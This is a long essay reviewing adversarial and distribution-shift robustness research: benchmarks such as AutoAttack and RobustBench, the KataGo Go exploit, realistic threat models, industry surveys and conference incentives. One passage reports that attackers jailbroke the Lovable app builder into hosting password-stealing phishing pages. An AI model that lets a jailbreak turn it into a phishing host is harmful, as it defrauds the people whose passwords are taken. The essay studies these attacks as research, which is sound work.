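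CLIP does badly on images unlike those it was trained on. It reads only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a very simple method that works directly on the pixels. OpenAI's researchers found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data, and wrote that CLIP does little to solve the underlying brittleness and instead relies on training data broad enough to make nearly everything familiar. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models except on natural shifts.

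The view is therefore more convincing if "better models" means models trained on broader data rather than models with higher clean accuracy. A paper that assembles a more varied dataset may do more for robustness, and so deserve more credit, than one that proposes a robust training method, even if nobody would classify it as robustness research. Fang and colleagues say dataset design is sometimes overlooked.

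### Datasets on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Clean accuracy can mislead when the training data contain a clue that is unreliable in new data. Suppose that a photograph's background matches the correct label 95% of the time in the training data but only 20% of the time in new data, while the object's shape gives the right answer 90% of the time in both. A model that relies on the background will beat one that relies on shape on the clean test, 95% to 90%, but will lose on the new data, 20% to 90%. Choosing by clean accuracy would therefore select the less robust model.

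This happens with real data too, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed with the cancer images. They did the following:

1. They took ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.
2. They retrained the last layer of each network ten times, again with different random starts.
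3. They tested the result after each of ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 models.

In nearly every network, further passes raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the unseen hospital. The pattern became much clearer when Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 models with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. They also used standard training methods on five other datasets and found some conflict in four.

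Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under a shift because of how researchers choose which models to examine. Researchers usually train every model for a fixed time or keep the version with the highest clean accuracy, and both habits discard the versions that would reveal the conflict. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models from the tenth training pass and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared. They also criticise a study that tuned every method to 98–99% clean accuracy and then reported no relationship with accuracy under a shift, since it was unlikely to find one with so little variation in clean accuracy.

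This objection doesn't account for every disappointing result from robustness methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found almost no benefit from special methods even when they chose settings using data from the test source. Teney and colleagues also admit that it is hard to say how common the conflict is. In their main experiment with ordinary training, clean accuracy varied very little.

Later work suggests that the relationship between accuracy and robustness can reverse without unusual conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training examples together with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse it. Developers also can't easily tell in advance whether the relationship will hold or reverse. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that try to predict a model's accuracy under a shift in the data and found that they fail on datasets with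 strong misleading clues.

Asking authors to match the best clean accuracy is a mistake for such datasets. A reviewer might reject the version of a model that works best at a new hospital because it scores a point too low at the old ones. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures instead.

### Go programs and stronger models

Game-playing programs are a hard test of whether more capable systems resist attackers better. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so its training was entirely about coping with an opponent, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. If skill made a system robust, KataGo should have been very hard to exploit.

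Superhuman skill at Go did not make the program KataGo robust. A team that included Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, trained a program specifically to beat it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from FAR.AI, reports that this program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used for KataGo. The same strategy worked against two other strong Go programs. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still succeeded when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay people.

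Fixing one weakness did not make KataGo safe. The team first found a rather trivial trick and patched the program against it. Gleave recalls that the attack then made so little progress that they considered stopping its training, but they let it continue because they had spare processors. A few days later, the attacking program learned a new strategy and began to win. Later attempts to harden Go programs have also had limited success.

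Results from one board game can't settle the question for all systems, and FAR.AI's article accepts that greater ability often does improve robustness. Pre-training image classifiers on more data, for example, makes them harder to attack. The article objects to the assumption that the problem will disappear by itself as systems improve. Gleave himself moved towards thinking that scale improves robustness less than it had seemed to.

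Large language models are a more important case than a Go program because they are much more general. FAR.AI's article cites 2022 work in which a language model remained exploitable after a lot of adversarial training. If newer models have improved against average attacks but hardly against the best ones, as Rando and colleagues suggest, the accuracy view is a reasonable guide for a company worried about casual misuse but a poor one for a company that expects a determined attacker.

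### Why a result can seem both unlikely and obvious

Before the Go attack worked, a number of people told Gleave that the project was a waste of time. About half thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would find such a weakness. The other half thought such weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident. This is an informal recollection, and Gleave regrets not surveying people at the time, but it shows how a robustness project can look worthless for two opposite reasons.

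A short calculation shows what goes wrong. The amount that someone expects to learn from a yes-or-no experiment, measured in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability they give to "yes". Suppose the first group gave the attack a 5% chance and the second gave it 95%. Each group would expect to learn about 0.29 bits. But someone who had no idea which group to believe would put the chance at 50% and expect to learn a full bit, more than three times as much. The experiment is valuable because the field disagrees, and people who are sure of the answer don't see that value.

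People who think a weakness is unlikely will advise a student not to look for it, so the paper may never be written, while people who think it is obvious will be unimpressed by the finished paper. If half of all reviewers thought the result obvious and a conference assigned four at random, at least two of the four would think so about 69% of the time.

The second group was right that KataGo had a weakness. Gleave expected one too, but did not know how hard it would be to find. The project also found that a fairly simple method and a fraction of KataGo's training budget were enough, which nobody could have inferred from a general belief that machine learning systems are fragile. The finished paper did get a fair amount of attention.

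Accuracy papers rarely have this problem. Most people expect the ImageNet record to rise again, but researchers who raise it still get credit because nobody had reached that score before.

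## The view that there are enough robustness papers, on unrealistic problems

Some critics think the field has plenty of robustness papers, but that too many study attacks nobody would carry out. Adversarial robustness is one of the largest topics at ICLR, and the conference seems to accept papers on it at about the normal rate. If these critics are right, work on attacks that real systems face is scarce. Their argument applies mostly to attackers and much less to distribution shift.

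### What a real attacker would do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all used the same rules. The attacker receives a random input, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues instead started from systems that people have a reason to attack, and asked what each attacker could submit.

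| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody could notice | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that delivers a certain message or function | Spam and malware |
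| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid. The video site runs a model that compares streams with the official broadcast and shuts down copies. Under the usual rules, the pirate could change each pixel by only a few levels. But the viewers just want to see the fight, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a thick border or a film of somebody's television, all tricks that pirates already use. Cropping can change many pixels by far more than 8 levels, so a defence that works perfectly within an 8-level limit gives no guarantee against it. Even moving a picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, usually counts as a large change under the standard distance measures.

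Defence papers often mention an attacker who makes subtle marks on a stop sign so that self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

They also tested Mądry and colleagues' defence for MNIST's handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated limit. When they changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six tries.

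The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on such images. An attacker needs about 21 images on average to find a mistake if the model's accuracy on them is 95.2%, but only about 8 if it is 87.3%, as it is for Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with this part of the argument. He thought that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. An ordinary network makes few mistakes on unaltered photographs, but altering a photograph by a single step along the gradient will usually produce one.

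### Why the problem spread anyway

Goodfellow and two colleagues originally intended small pixel changes as an easily scored toy problem, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, that had not happened by 2018, because the best methods optimized the score directly and did not resist other kinds of change.

The problem spread because it suits the publication system. It has a formula, ready-made datasets such as CIFAR-10, and a score for comparing new methods with earlier ones. A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, adds that researchers can define the problem in one short equation and work on it without knowing about any particular application. Gilmer and colleagues also took the number of papers as a sign that measurable rules make follow-up research easier.

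The boxing stream has none of these advantages. Nobody has a formula for whether an altered video is still worth watching, so people would have to judge that. Researchers would also need access to the site's detection system or a realistic copy of it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that systems open to this kind of testing are hard to find and that realistic copies are hard to build. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) adds that the field lacks tools and even "publication homes" for research on whole systems.

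If they are right, robustness research can be overcrowded on some problems and hard to publish on others. A paper on small pixel changes fits a familiar format, while one on a video site's piracy filter has to justify its threat model, its data and how it measures success. Carlini made a similar complaint in 2020, that good papers with narrow threat models don't get accepted.

Gilmer and colleagues suggested that authors either model a real attacker or keep studying small changes without presenting the work as security. Earlier researchers had modeled a real attacker when they built a spam filter to cope with deliberately misspelled words. Small changes could still be worth studying without the security claim, since errors are worth understanding whether or not anyone exploits them.

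Carlini returned to the subject in a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, in which he compared progress on defences with progress in image generation. By then, a generator could draw a corgi in sunglasses riding a bike through Times Square, far beyond what was possible in 2014. Robustness had made no comparable progress since 2013. Carlini argued that difficulty alone did not explain this, because cryptographers had taken less than six years to reach a nearly perfect cipher, AES. After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, people were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

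The comparison with cryptography is a little unfair, because the designers of a cipher can choose almost any way of scrambling a message, while a robust classifier also has to classify images correctly. Carlini did acknowledge some progress, in that researchers had learned how to test defences properly if they tried hard, and certified robustness had reached ImageNet.

In the talk, Carlini gave three possible reasons to study the subject: to improve robustness in general, against the worst possible attack, or against practical attacks. He thought researchers "still have a chance" with the third, and asked for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

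### How much companies want robust models

If robustness papers addressed an urgent practical need, companies should be asking for the results. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

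The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten named poisoning, six theft of the model, and only two adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered road signs, though few of these organisations made cars or drones.

This is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems, because only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to protect their systems and wanted guidance. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning software was already safe. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear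 difference. That suggests some of the indifference comes from unfamiliarity, but the study surveyed only 12 people.

One engineer told Siva Kumar and colleagues that no system is immune to spoofing, but that it would help to know the expected performance and the worst possible outcome. Researchers could provide this information by measuring robustness well, even without a new defence.

To learn what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. A security company also gave them data from its detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found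 decades-old tricks.

So these attackers mostly caused trouble by creating a distribution shift, which makes the usual separation between attacks and shifts look artificial. A method that copes better with unfamiliar pages might stop more phishing than one that resists tiny changes to familiar pages.

The phishing data can't rule out more sophisticated attacks, though. The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss an attack that made the detector confidently classify a harmful page as safe. Victims may also never discover such an attack or report it to a database. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

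Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 anti-phishing contest in which teams tried to fool a detector with as few attempts as possible. The winning team used 320 attempts and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Ranking attacks by the number of attempts, as research papers often do, can therefore fail to reflect how much human time an attack takes. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

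### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need robust models, and offer a simple cost comparison. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, p the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and r the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on altered inputs as on unaltered ones. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models break even when

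(1 − p) × z = r × p × (*A* − z)

The left side is the harm from the robust model's extra mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the right side is the harm it prevents by stopping attacks. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers have altered 1% of inputs.

| Cost of a successful attack | Lowest worthwhile accuracy for the robust model |
|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 94.05% |
| 10 times an ordinary error | 86.3% |
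| 100 times an ordinary error | 47.3% |

Raff and colleagues give the first row as their example, and the others follow from the same formula. Robustness seems not worthwhile for almost everyone in the first row, but well worthwhile in the third. They accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. They also assume that robust models are more accurate on altered inputs than they are in practice, so the real thresholds would be higher.

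A company therefore has to know how often attackers target it and what each attack costs. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which would put a rough upper limit on p.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight publicised attacks and recommended robust machine learning as part of the remedy in only two. In one of these, attackers could disguise malware from an antivirus product by adding text from the product's list of trusted files. The product ran on customers' computers, where anyone could study it. In a more typical case, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. The researchers would have made people register in person and given them a cryptographic key.

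Eight cases are too few to support a claim about most companies, and the researchers relied partly on their own judgement to rate how realistic each type of attack is. They still recommend robust models for governments, banks and firms whose models go into many customers' products. They also defend research on attacks and defences as basic science, because it helps to explain what models learn.

AI developers publish some robustness research, but it is not their main safety topic. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

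| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) | 24% |
| Robustness | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 11% |

Robustness came third, with ten papers, which suggests that companies do have a use for it. The count may understate how much they value it, because publishing some kinds of robustness research would help attackers get around a company's safeguards, as Delaney and colleagues note. Human feedback, by contrast, also makes chatbots more useful to customers, so companies have a commercial reason to study it.

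### Overstated failures in language research

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that language processing researchers have reacted to hype by making false or misleading claims about what the field's best systems can't do. They often do this by citing tests of outdated models.

Bowman's main example is a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang altered SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, in ways that fooled models but not people. Later models did much better on the altered questions, even though scores on the original test rose only a little.

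| Model | Year | Score on original questions | Score on altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

Papers, including one that won an award, nevertheless kept citing the 2017 result as though it described current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and the median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Some delay is reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and researchers often want to reproduce earlier results. But the delay can matter a great deal. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model that researchers could have analysed in almost the same way scored 96%.

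Another problem is that people build some tests from questions a particular model gets wrong. That model will score zero on them, however rare its mistakes are elsewhere. Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that such tests guarantee poor results for current models and hide the abilities researchers want to measure.

These examples suggest that researchers in language processing can also earn publications and citations by finding faults in other people's models, although Bowman did not compare acceptance rates. The SQuAD scores also show a real weakness that shrank but did not disappear, since XLNet still lost 20 points on the altered questions.

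Bowman proposes a rule for authors and reviewers. A paper that reports a failure should make clear which model failed, whether that model is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it. This would make exaggerated reports of failure harder to publish without discouraging honest ones.

### Toy problems and deployed chatbots

People who study tiny changes can reply that a simple problem is a sensible first step. An attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails on small changes can't be secure against every attack. This is a good reason to study small changes, but it doesn't show that a defence against them would also work against large ones. The MNIST defence resisted small changes but failed when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background.

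Attacks that use gradients can also reveal weaknesses that real attackers, who don't compute gradients, could exploit. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which studies attacks on a malware detector in real use, points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever worked best. Gradients make this search more efficient, but it can be done without them. The study is also an example of the practical work that Carlini asked for.

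Since 2023, chatbots have made it harder to argue that robustness research studies unrealistic problems. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot can write the whole prompt, doesn't need to hide the attack from a human observer and may benefit from it directly. *Incident 1016* in the AI Incident Database concerns Lovable, an AI service for building web apps. Attackers reportedly jailbroke it to create and host phishing pages with fake login forms that stole passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues had found no incident involving adversarial examples in the same database, but they searched it before most companies had deployed chatbots.

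The Lovable case is based on allegations, and one report can't show how common such attacks are. Grosse and colleagues could assemble only 32 AI security incidents for *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, and the public reports often left out facts needed to work out the attackers' motives. Many of the incidents happened because organisations had ignored ordinary security and privacy practices, which fits Raff and colleagues' advice to fix the surrounding system first.

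The incident record therefore supports research on attacks against deployed systems much better than it supports more work on tiny pixel changes. But Rando and colleagues found that jailbreaks lack the agreed definition and simple score that made pixel changes so convenient to publish on. Researchers who move to this more realistic problem may find it harder to convince reviewers that they have made progress.

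## Where the views make different predictions, and what rule changes show

All six views can explain why robustness papers might struggle, so it's hard to use the existing record to choose between them. They differ more clearly in what they predict will happen when someone changes the rules.

| View | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Measurement | A trusted standard test makes published scores hold up and makes good defences easier to publish |
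| Benchmark competition | A robustness leaderboard attracts authors, and scores climb quickly |
| Reviewing and careers | New acceptance rules produce kinds of paper that used to be rare |
| Cost | Neither a better test nor new rules help much, and most gains come from extra data and computing power |
| Accuracy brings robustness | General models overtake models built to be robust |
| Unrealistic problems | A better test leads to more work on small pixel changes, but not on the attacks that real systems face |

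Conferences and researchers have changed several rules since 2020, but none of these changes was a controlled experiment. Over the same years, researchers gained far more computing power, image generators became good enough to supply training data, and many people moved from working on image classifiers to working on chatbots.

### A standard test for defences

In March 2020, Croce and Hein, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack. It runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model, so authors can't weaken the test by choosing bad settings:

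- A gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when fewer than three quarters of the recent ones have raised the model's error, and then continues from the best altered image so far.
- The same search with a different measure of error. It aims at up to nine wrong labels in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model.
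- Square Attack, which ignores gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image.

The second attack deals with a common way of hiding gradients. A network gives each label a score and picks the highest. If someone multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the network makes exactly the same decisions, but it appears so certain of them that the computer rounds the usual gradient to zero. Croce and Hein replaced the usual measure of error with a ratio, which in its simplest form is

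−( score of the correct label − best score of a wrong label ) ÷ ( highest score − third-highest score )

If the correct label scores 9 and the next two score 5 and 1, the result is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 still gives −0.5, so this trick no longer works.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. On one model from a 2020 paper, the first attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the second reduced it to zero. The paper had reported 31.4%.

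Croce and Hein tested 49 models from recent papers, not counting defences that use randomness. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower score than the paper had reported. The score fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's score was 0.03 points higher than the reported score, which came from an attack that needed much more computation.

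Most of the errors were smaller, with a median drop of about 4 points among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at the limit of 8 brightness levels. But the large errors were concentrated among the models with the highest published scores. The top two, at 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, which put them 17th and 22nd. A reviewer in 2019 who favoured papers with the highest reported robust accuracy would therefore often have chosen those with the worst testing.

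In October 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard. To keep the test reliable, they excluded three kinds of defence:

- models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those that round their inputs
- models that use randomness, so the same image can get different labels on different runs
- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image, which makes gradients very expensive or impossible to compute.

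They argued that these designs often just make standard attacks fail, and that each would need its own time-consuming adaptive attack. They preferred reliable scores to a leaderboard open to everyone, and acknowledged that the restriction could bias the leaderboard. An author with a sound randomised defence therefore can't use the leaderboard to convince a reviewer.

To enter the leaderboard, authors need a public paper and normally have to share the trained model, which the organisers then test themselves. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, a sign that the model may be hiding its gradients. One model set off this warning. Its paper had reported a score of 52.4% and AutoAttack found 18.50%, but running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one lowered the score to 7.40%. The leaderboard also accepts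 results from outsiders' attacks and uses the lowest score anyone has obtained.

This last rule still matters. Amini and colleagues' filtered model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues' published model table lists it at only 73.10%. That is lower than the 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model, to which Amini and colleagues had added their filter. A second model with the same filter also scores lower than its unfiltered original, at 68.94% against 71.07%. Someone probably found an attack suited to the filter. An error of about 2 points can still change who holds the record, but it is much smaller than many of the errors Croce and Hein found in 2020.

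The measurement view is therefore right that a standard test makes scores more trustworthy. But AutoAttack wasn't the only cause of the improvement, because Tramèr and colleagues published their attacks on thirteen defences in the same year, and these would have made authors more careful anyway.

### What the leaderboard changed

Better measurement doesn't seem to have sped up progress. The table shows selected records on CIFAR-10 at the 8-level limit. All the scores, including the one for Mądry and colleagues' older model, come from AutoAttack or a stronger combination of attacks.

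| Model's first appearance or venue | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 44.04% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 59.53% |
| Posted online, October 2020 | 65.87% |
| Posted online, March 2021 | 66.56% |
| ICML 2023 | 70.69% |
| ICML 2024 | 73.71% |

The record rose by about 15 points in the two years before AutoAttack and by about 14 in the five years after it. Later points may be harder to gain, so the slowdown doesn't prove AutoAttack made no difference. But the benchmark view predicts faster progress once researchers had a single trusted number to compete on.

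Much of the progress also depended on extra data. Croce and colleagues observed that the best models were still variants of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, with improvements such as more data. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) argues that leaderboard entries differ so much in network design, training budget and artificial data that it is hard to tell how much the training method contributed.

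Comparing models with the same network design removes one of these differences, network size. WideResNet-28-10, a medium-sized network, reached 59.53% in 2019 and 67.73% in a NeurIPS 2024 paper. That gain of about 8 points is over half of the total improvement. The later models could still have used more training images and computation, so the comparison doesn't separate better methods from more resources. The leaderboard's history fits the cost view fairly well, though that view alone would not have predicted that a better test would show so many leading models had been ranked too high.

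The model table also provides some evidence about reviewers. Of its 75 robust CIFAR-10 models at this limit, 36 come from papers at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Between March 2021 and early 2023, no model in the table beat 66.56%. Seven of the papers in the table appeared at those three conferences from NeurIPS 2021 to ICLR 2023, with best scores between 57.81% and 66.10%. Some used smaller networks than the record holder, so their lower scores were still impressive. Reviewers evidently don't insist on a new record in robust accuracy, though the table doesn't show how many similar papers they rejected.

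The leaderboard has not attracted a growing number of authors either. It had 63 CIFAR-10 entries at the 8-level limit around 2021. Bunzel counted 98 entries in July 2026, all from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Either researchers stopped sending in models or the organisers stopped adding them. The field's shift to chatbots is one plausible reason.

The evidence here fits the view that the field studies unrealistic problems. Croce and colleagues themselves warned that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, and they named several possible additions, including visible patches stuck onto an image. But in 2026 Bunzel found only four categories of attack, all of which still limit the attacker to small changes measured by L∞ or L₂. The organisers did add a new kind of distribution shift in 2022, using more realistic image corruptions such as fog that thickens with distance.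 These were easier to add because they require only a set of altered images and no attacker.

### Defences with a proof

Certified defences come with a proof of robustness, and a later attack can't invalidate a correct proof. If poor measurement were the only obstacle to publishing robustness work, certified defences should have become the easiest kind to publish.

For one MNIST model, a proof left only a narrow range of possible values for robust accuracy. The attack in the original paper gave 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The paper had also proved a lower bound of 93.32%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points, and nobody needs to spend years trying to break the model. It was also the most robust MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, so having a proof did not mean accepting a lower score.

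On colour photographs, certified defences have usually been less robust than adversarial training, and the RobustBench leaderboard gives authors no extra credit for a proof. It accepts models with proofs but ranks them by their score under attack, like any other model. Croce and colleagues left out proven lower bounds because these often greatly underestimate robustness, which is a sensible choice for estimating how robust a model is.

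The comparison favours the cost view over the measurement view. Researchers can largely remove the doubt about a defence, but for photographs this lowers the score. The comparison also gives the benchmark view some support, because the best-known robustness leaderboard ranks entries by a number that doesn't reflect the main advantage of certified work. Certified work differs in other ways too, since its proofs require mathematical skill that many authors and reviewers lack.

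### General models against specialised ones

The accuracy view predicts that models built for general use will overtake models built for robustness. This has not happened for attacks that make small pixel changes. Ordinary networks still have almost no resistance to these attacks, and every leading model in Croce and colleagues' table is robust because of a method designed for that purpose.

In the same source, an ordinary model was 74.4% accurate on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarially trained models, and adversarial training does help on average across all the kinds of damage in that test. Still, someone who needs a model for foggy roads should not choose it by its score under attack.

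CLIP overtook specialised methods on natural distribution shifts, though probably because of its varied training data rather than its clean accuracy. The prediction holds for some shifts but fails for adversarial attacks.

Some researchers now combine the two kinds of model. *MixedNUTS*, a 2024 paper in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), mixes the answers of a robust classifier with those of a more accurate one that has no robust training. The combined model has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Progress on accuracy can therefore help robustness, but only because someone set out to make the combination robust.

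### New places to publish

The clearest test of the reviewing view comes from outside robustness. Vanschoren reports in *Benchmarking (in) AI research* that only 4 of 1,903 accepted NeurIPS papers had introduced new datasets and 10 had introduced benchmarks when the conference decided to create a separate track for such work. The track opened in 2021 and accepted 174 of 484 submissions (36%) in its first year, according to Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. That is about twelve times the earlier total of 14 dataset and benchmark papers.

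When Vanschoren and Yeung announced the track, they wrote that many researchers tested their methods on whatever data was convenient, even if it didn't represent real applications. Reviewers of ordinary papers look for new methods, which a dataset doesn't offer. After the conference began judging datasets by separate criteria, hundreds of authors submitted work.

Some of the 174 papers would probably have appeared elsewhere without the track, so research overall grew less than the number of papers at NeurIPS. Interest in training data was also growing at the time. But little else could explain a twelvefold jump in a single year, so the result is strong evidence that acceptance rules affect what researchers submit.

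The new track then became harder to get into. Submissions rose to 987 in 2023 and 1,820 in 2024, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). By 2024 the acceptance rate had fallen to 25.3%, close to the main conference's, as organisers aligned the two sets of standards. A special venue may therefore make neglected work easier to publish for only a few years, though by then the work may be respected enough not to need the help.

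RobustBench was published in the new track in 2021, so robustness research has benefited directly at least once. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track the Evaluations & Datasets Track and widened its scope. A submission no longer has to "beat a baseline", and the organisers invite negative results, critiques of existing tests and attempts to make those tests fail. A paper showing that a popular jailbreak test overstates a chatbot's safety would fit this description well. The first papers under these rules are due to be presented at the December 2026 conference, so it is too early to see an effect on robustness research.

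TMLR, founded in 2022, also changed the rules by asking reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. It doesn't require a large gain over earlier work. In principle, this suits a careful author who accurately reports 43% robust accuracy for a defence, or even one whose defence failed for an interesting reason. TMLR published the robustness paper *MixedNUTS*, for example, even though its robust accuracy was 4 points below the record.

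There is little sign that TMLR has become a centre for such work. Among 110 papers dated August 2026 in TMLR's *Accepted papers*, none has "adversarial" in its title. One is about backdoors and at least two are about distribution shift. If adversarial robustness had the same 2.8% share as at ICLR, there would be about three papers on it. However, titles don't reveal every paper's subject, and one month is a small sample.

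One reason more researchers don't submit careful defences to TMLR may be that journal papers get less attention. However, NeurIPS is featuring 88 journal papers in 2026, and 64 of them come from TMLR. If visibility was the problem, more researchers should choose TMLR for this work over the next few years.

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in 2023, is a third approach. Its organisers wanted to unite researchers on attacks, defences and related subjects, who had published for years at separate security and machine learning conferences. A specialist conference can also make it easier to find reviewers who know how to test a defence. Carlini named the lack of such reviewers as one of the main shortages elsewhere.

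SaTML's first programme included a paper on robust vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The paper's best CIFAR-10 model had 57.58% robust accuracy, 9 points below the record. This doesn't show that SaTML was more lenient, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were accepting papers with similar scores at the time. To test the reviewing view, someone would have to check whether defences published at SaTML withstand later attacks more often than those published at the general conferences.

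### A track for refutations

None of these venues was designed for papers that overturn an earlier result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a conference track for them in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They point out that conferences, unlike journals, generally can't retract a flawed paper or attach a correction to it. A researcher who finds a serious error can write a blog post or a comment on the reviewing website, but few people will see it and no independent expert will have checked it.

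Conferences sometimes publish critiques in their main programme. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these are often harder to get accepted, because many reviewers don't care about the criticised paper and a few have ties to its authors. The researchers propose judging critiques on whether they are rigorous, constructive and about something important. They would also let the criticised authors respond and have the conference link the critique to the original paper.

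They discuss three objections:

- *Conferences already publish important refutations.* This is more convincing for robustness than for most subjects, because Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award for breaking other people's defences. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such successes are too rare for a field that needs regular correction.
- *The track would encourage petty or hostile papers.* They take this seriously, and hope that strict criteria and a right of reply would prevent it.
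- *Refutations can be wrong too.* One of their examples is about robustness. Researchers claimed that a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found mistakes in their own experiments and had to revise the claim.

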